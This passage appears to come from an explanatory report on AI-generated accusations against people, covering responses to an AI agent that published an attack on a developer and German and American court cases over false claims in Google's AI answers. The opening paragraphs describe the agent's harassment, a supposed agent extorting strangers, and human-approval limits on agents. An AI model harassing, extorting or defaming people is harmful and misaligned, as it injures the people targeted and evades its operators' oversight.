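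Several of Shambaugh's readers preferred technical limits. Nenad N argued that restrictions should sit in the software beneath the personality file, where neither a careless operator nor the agent can remove them. Curtis was building a system that holds important actions until a person approves them. Both were promoting their own projects, but such limits would address the weakness in this case, where a text file was the main restraint on what the agent published. They would also make the agent less convenient. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, wrote that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous", and that making it safe turns it back into something like ChatGPT.

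Software projects could also restrict who may submit code. Aaron Bockelie suggested accepting submissions only from people with a record of following a project's rules, but this would exclude many of the beginners Shambaugh had written the task for. Another reader, Borgquite, proposed charging agents $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, to make operators more careful. Someone replied that a determined agent might extort the money from strangers.

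It is unclear how common such attacks have become. On 14 November, Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and linked to Shambaugh's post.

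## False accusations in AI search answers, and what the courts have decided

Scott Shambaugh could read and reply to the article that accused him. A search-enabled chatbot can also accuse someone even when no article has. In August 2026 a doctor in western Germany learned from a colleague that Google was describing him as a convicted sex offender. The newspaper articles Google cited never named him.

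### From accurate articles to a false conviction

The doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until the end of June. Anyone who searched for his name and "Freistellung" (German for suspension from work) in Google Search's AI Mode, where a language model writes the answer, got what read like a news report. Schebitz (2026) summarises its claims in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*: that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, that the hospital had suspended and dismissed him, that a court had given him a suspended sentence for sexual coercion, and that he had left with a six-figure settlement.

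Nobody had ever filed a criminal complaint against the doctor. The events apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the judges who later heard the case already knew that the prosecution was real and that the defendant was someone else.

The two parts of the query probably matched pages about different men. The name would match pages about a professor who had held a senior post at the hospital and left. "Freistellung" would match articles about the offender, another professor who had held a senior post there and left. If those articles withheld his name, as German newspapers often do, they identified him only by his rank and workplace, which also fitted the man named in the query. The model then combined the two men into one. Only Google could confirm this, because nobody else can see the text the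 model retrieved.

A model can also confuse people who have different names but appear in the same story. In 2023 ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had actually exposed, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes. ChatGPT almost certainly produced this from its training, without a search, but retrieved pages can lead to the same error. If the roofer had testified against a supplier who cheated customers, accurate reports would repeatedly put his name near the word "fraud", and a short summary could easily omit that he was a witness.

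A summary can also combine statements about unrelated subjects. This happened to a Munich publisher, whose lawsuit led to the most detailed judgment so far on who is responsible for an AI search answer.

### Two German courts hold Google responsible

In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced a Google AI Overview that began with "Ja" (yes). Two versions that month accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions, changing its name to avoid detection and charging for services after phone calls that never took place. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche", so a reader could see the accusation without having suspected the publisher of anything.

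The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. It didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses. On 28 May, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for a linked page only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation of their rights. They reason that a search engine can't check the whole web in advance, and that people can't use the web without search engines. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to an AI Overview, because Google could compare its own text with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can still find pages without an overview.

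The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it organised and assessed the results in its own words, gave readers advice and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had little protection against falsehoods that were not obvious at first sight. It couldn't have sued the linked websites, because they had not accused it of anything.

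In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. One unusual part is how it treats opinions. The judges classed the phrase about disreputable business practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. They still banned the phrase, because it rested on false facts and because text generated by an algorithm doesn't express anyone's conviction. On this view, Google has a weaker claim to free speech for a chatbot's statement about the roofer than a neighbour would have for the same words.

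The publisher won only in part. The judges allowed the statement that it worked with a particular debt collector, because the publisher had not shown this to be false and it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. They also refused to ban a general accusation that readers might infer but that neither overview made. The roofer might therefore have nothing specific to challenge if an answer only made him sound dubious.

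On 28 August, the day he heard about the answer, the doctor asked Google to delete it, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen prohibited three versions of the text, relying heavily on the Munich judgment. AI Mode, like AI Overviews, writes its answers from search results, so both German cases involved live search.

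The Aachen judges added that Google could have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the mistake. This is questionable as a general test, because models in the experiments with planted pages rated their own corrupted answers as fairly credible, and a model might also withdraw a true accusation if the guilty person objected firmly enough. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have been a better check, since none of them named the doctor.

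Both rulings are interim decisions by first-instance courts. The Aachen court issued its ruling without hearing Google first, according to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google disagreed with the Munich ruling, planned to appeal, and said the case concerned narrow errors, not the way AI Overviews work in general. Pfitzer also mentions a comparable German decision against X over false statements by Grok.

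A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June, in a trademark case about AI answers that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the judges saw those answers as a way of presenting search results, because the text stayed close to the linked pages and each statement had its own link. Trademark law and defamation law use different tests, so the decisions don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that a company is least likely to be held liable when its model summarises pages faithfully, even though a faithful summary of a false page can hurt someone as much as an unfaithful summary can.

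### Four American lawsuits

American claimants have mostly sued for damages, and none of the four cases below had produced an award by mid-November 2026. The second column contains the claimants' allegations.

| Case | What the system allegedly stated | Live search? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Almost certainly not | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
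| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general was suing a solar company | Yes, an AI Overview | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Not established | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An author was serving life for murdering three women | Yes, AI Overviews | Judge allowed part of it in September 2026 |

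The Walters case is the only one a court has decided on its merits. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The chatbot replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of stealing from a gun-rights group as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the lawsuit made no such accusation. A Georgia court gave summary judgment for OpenAI, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. As 報新聞 reports, the judge found that Riehl had not believed the answer, that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed.

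On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the Wolf River case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed the company. Wolf River claimed in a letter that Google's defamation had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. No court has examined that figure, but if the company can document lost contracts, it would have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

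In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim, so she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and argued for his execution. His complaint also covers Gemini and Gemma. Gemma is a downloadable model with no search engine of its own, so at least some of the alleged statements probably came from training or were invented.

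Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. His evidence is the chatbot's own output, which included statements to that effect. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory is weak because a language model doesn't normally have access to the records of its own training and can make up a confession just as it can make up an accusation. Google's internal documents would be far better evidence, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to ask for them.

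Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed amount, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers. Because the case was settled, it produced no ruling that other claimants could rely on.

James Keene's lawsuit is the closest American parallel to the German cases. Keene got close to the suspected serial killer Larry Hall in prison and informed on him for the FBI, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. Hall is serving life without parole. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court file, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was also serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. If the allegation is right, the model probably attributed Hall's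 sentence to Keene.

Keene says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised privately, blaming an unknown error by its AI. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue. In his amended complaint of 14 October, Keene alleges that an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, and that other overviews that summer and autumn called him a drug and gun dealer and a former "kingpin". These later descriptions may be harder to challenge in court, because Keene did go to prison for a drug offence and disputes only the claims about guns and the scale of his dealing. He asks for at least $2.5 million in one part of the complaint and apparently $250 million in another, without explaining the difference.

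### What the companies argued

Google argued in Munich that the links showed readers that the overview relied on other people's pages, and let them check it. The judges replied that a publisher is responsible for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They compared the overview to a headline, since German courts already recognise that many people read only the front page. They also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone knew they had to open every link before trusting it.

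In both German cases, a reader who opened the links could have spotted the error, because the cited articles were about someone else. But the links also made the answers look better supported than they were. A reader who saw a law firm's article listed as a source had little reason to suspect it was about another company.

Disclaimers have had mixed results. In the Walters case, OpenAI's warnings about errors counted in its favour when the judge considered what a reasonable reader would believe. The Munich judges found no indication in the overview that it might be unreliable. In Keene's case, Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described overviews as starting points for research. The two sides disagreed about whether the notice had appeared, so Judge Durkin could not dismiss the claim on that basis.

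A general warning should carry less weight when the answer is specific. The homeowner can learn from "AI may include mistakes" that some answers are wrong, but the warning gives her no reason to doubt this one, which names a crime, a sentence and a source.

Because the facts were unusual, OpenAI succeeded in arguing that nobody had believed the answer. Walters could point to only one reader, a journalist summarising a document he could check. A false answer about the doctor was available to every patient, colleague and employer who entered similar words. The argument is also less useful under German law. The Munich judges asked how a reasonable, unbiased public would understand the text, so the publisher did not have to produce a reader whom the text had deceived.

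The requirement of fault probably explains most of the difference between the German and American results. A German court can ban a false statement without finding that the company was careless. The publisher and the doctor asked only for such a ban, and neither ruling awarded damages. Walters had to show negligence. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

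Keene's complaints to Google are therefore his most important evidence. After a company has apologised for falsely reporting that someone was sentenced to life in prison, it can't easily claim ignorance if the same error reappears a year later. It could still argue that each answer is new and that no employee knew about the later error. If courts accept this argument, a company might avoid liability because nobody there reads its answers, but if they reject it completely, one complaint could make the company responsible for every later mistake about the same person, even mistakes unrelated to the complaint.

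Google's more reasonable objection in Munich was that the publisher's complaint did not explain why the statements were untrue. It pointed to customers' online complaints about poor service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Dishonest businesses also ask search engines to remove true criticism, and a company that deletes whatever people object to would help them.

The Munich judges required Google to show that statements seriously damaging the publisher's reputation were probably true, and ruled that reviews by unknown users were not enough evidence. This goes further than requiring a model to match its sources. If a rival plants a false complaint about the roofer and a chatbot summarises it accurately, checking the summary against its source would reveal no mistake, but the chatbot's operator would still need better evidence under the Munich rule. The rule would also protect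 a dishonest roofer whose victims had written only anonymous reviews.

### Do EU rules on automated judgements apply?

The German courts relied on national law, but two EU laws seem to address automated judgments about people more directly. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

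A chatbot's answer to the homeowner doesn't obviously meet this definition, since she decides whether to hire the roofer. But the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise both companies could have avoided the rule, the agency because it didn't make the final choice and the bank because it didn't calculate the score.

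That reasoning could cover an employer that puts every applicant's name into a chatbot and rejects anyone it describes as untrustworthy, because the chatbot's answer effectively decides the outcome even if a person sends the rejection. Article 22 would apply even more clearly to an agent that rejected applicants by itself. If one of the exceptions for contracts or consent applied, the applicant could still demand that a person review the decision.

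The argument is weaker against the company that makes the chatbot. SCHUFA sold a standard score for a known purpose, while a general chatbot writes free text and usually has no information about whether the user is an employer or merely curious. The homeowner's search falls outside the GDPR because she is acting in a purely personal capacity, but this exemption doesn't extend to the chatbot's maker. Losing one roofing job may also be too small an effect for Article 22 to apply. The article therefore probably applies to organisations that delegate decisions to a chatbot, but not to most answers people get when they look someone up.

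Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some social scoring by companies as well as governments. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour.

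The roofer would have difficulty using this ban, because the homeowner asked only one question and reports about his building work are clearly relevant to whether she should hire him. The ban would fit much better if a letting agency used an AI agent to rate all its prospective tenants from years of social media posts and rejected some because of their hobbies or an old quarrel. Lawyers could still argue about whether a few sentences amount to a score, since the law doesn't require a number but was clearly written with systematic ratings in mind.

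Another part of Article 5 bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban wouldn't cover an answer that repeats a supposed conviction, because that is a claim about the past. An agent that inferred from a person's posts that he was likely to defraud its user would come closer to what the ban covers.

Even when these rules apply, they offer the person less than a defamation claim does. Neither Article 22 nor Article 5 requires a chatbot's answer to be true. The Munich judges noted that the parts of the AI Act then in force only let an affected party complain to a regulator and left existing claims under national law untouched. They also held that the GDPR did not protect the publisher, because the regulation covers only natural persons. The roofer could use the GDPR to challenge statements about himself, but a limited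 company in his name could not.

### Correcting an answer that changes every time

The GDPR has a general requirement that personal data be accurate, and it lets people demand that false data about them be corrected or erased. These rights work well for a record in a database, which someone can find and change. In the doctor's case, there may have been no false record. The model produced the accusation from articles that were accurate about another man, and erasing them would have removed legitimate reporting.

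Search engines in the EU must also remove some results for searches of a person's name when that person asks, a right that the Court of Justice recognised in 2014. This helps when a page about the person is outdated or false. It would not have helped the doctor, because the pages the answer was based on did not name him.

Companies can try to correct the answer instead. OpenAI lets people with or without an account request the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but they must explain what is wrong and provide identification. 報新聞 notes that OpenAI decides case by case and that a successful request affects only ChatGPT, not websites or search engines. Google has a feedback button below its AI Overviews and a separate form for legal complaints. In Munich, the publisher's lawyers first wrote to an email address that did not handle such complaints. Google sent them to the form, and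 more than three weeks after the first letter it asked for further information.

The most drastic correction is to stop a chatbot from discussing a person at all. Brian Hood dropped his planned lawsuit, mainly because of the cost. By February 2024, OpenAI had changed what the newer version of ChatGPT wrote about him, while the older version displayed an error message when users asked about him. Such a block prevents the accusation, but it also removes accurate information about the person, and blocking by name alone affects everyone with the same name.

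The accusation against the doctor came from a live search, but live search can sometimes correct an error. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of his children, mixing the invented crime with real details of his life. noyb said that the accusation had stopped once ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people. The model evidently used pages about the man instead of inventing a story.

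A court order is stronger than a feedback button because the company risks a fine if the statement returns. In Munich, Google argued that no order was necessary because its overview had already changed. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the old text again. LG Berlin II (2026) similarly records that Google's systems write a new text for every query, so the same question won't reliably produce the same answer.

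This makes it hard for anyone to confirm that a correction has worked. Suppose that a false accusation appears in a share q of the answers to a question, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the accusation appears in 5% of answers, someone who checks ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. It takes 59 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 other people ask, about 50 will see it. These numbers are illustrative, and real checks are harder because other people word their questions differently. The doctor's first request was about one combination of words, and later searches with other terms produced similar texts.

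The same variation makes it harder to prove that an accusation appeared. In Munich, Google disputed that it had, but the judges accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of the results page as evidence. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots showing the query, date and time, and Löffel Abrar suggests repeating the query several times to show that the error wasn't a one-off.

A company could also use software to check each answer before showing it, and block any sentence that accuses a named person of a crime unless a source makes the same accusation against someone of that name. This would have stopped the answer about the doctor, since none of the linked articles named him. To avoid confusing two people with the same name, the software would also have to compare ages, places and occupations. It would still not detect a planted page that named the right person.

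Later AI overviews about the Munich publisher warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious company, which shows that the system could tell them apart. People can try to make such a distinction clear themselves. The doctor, for example, could publish a page explaining that he is not the professor the court convicted, and a search might then return it. But that page would be the first to mention him in connection with the crime, and a summary that dropped the word "not" could cite it as a source for the false accusation.
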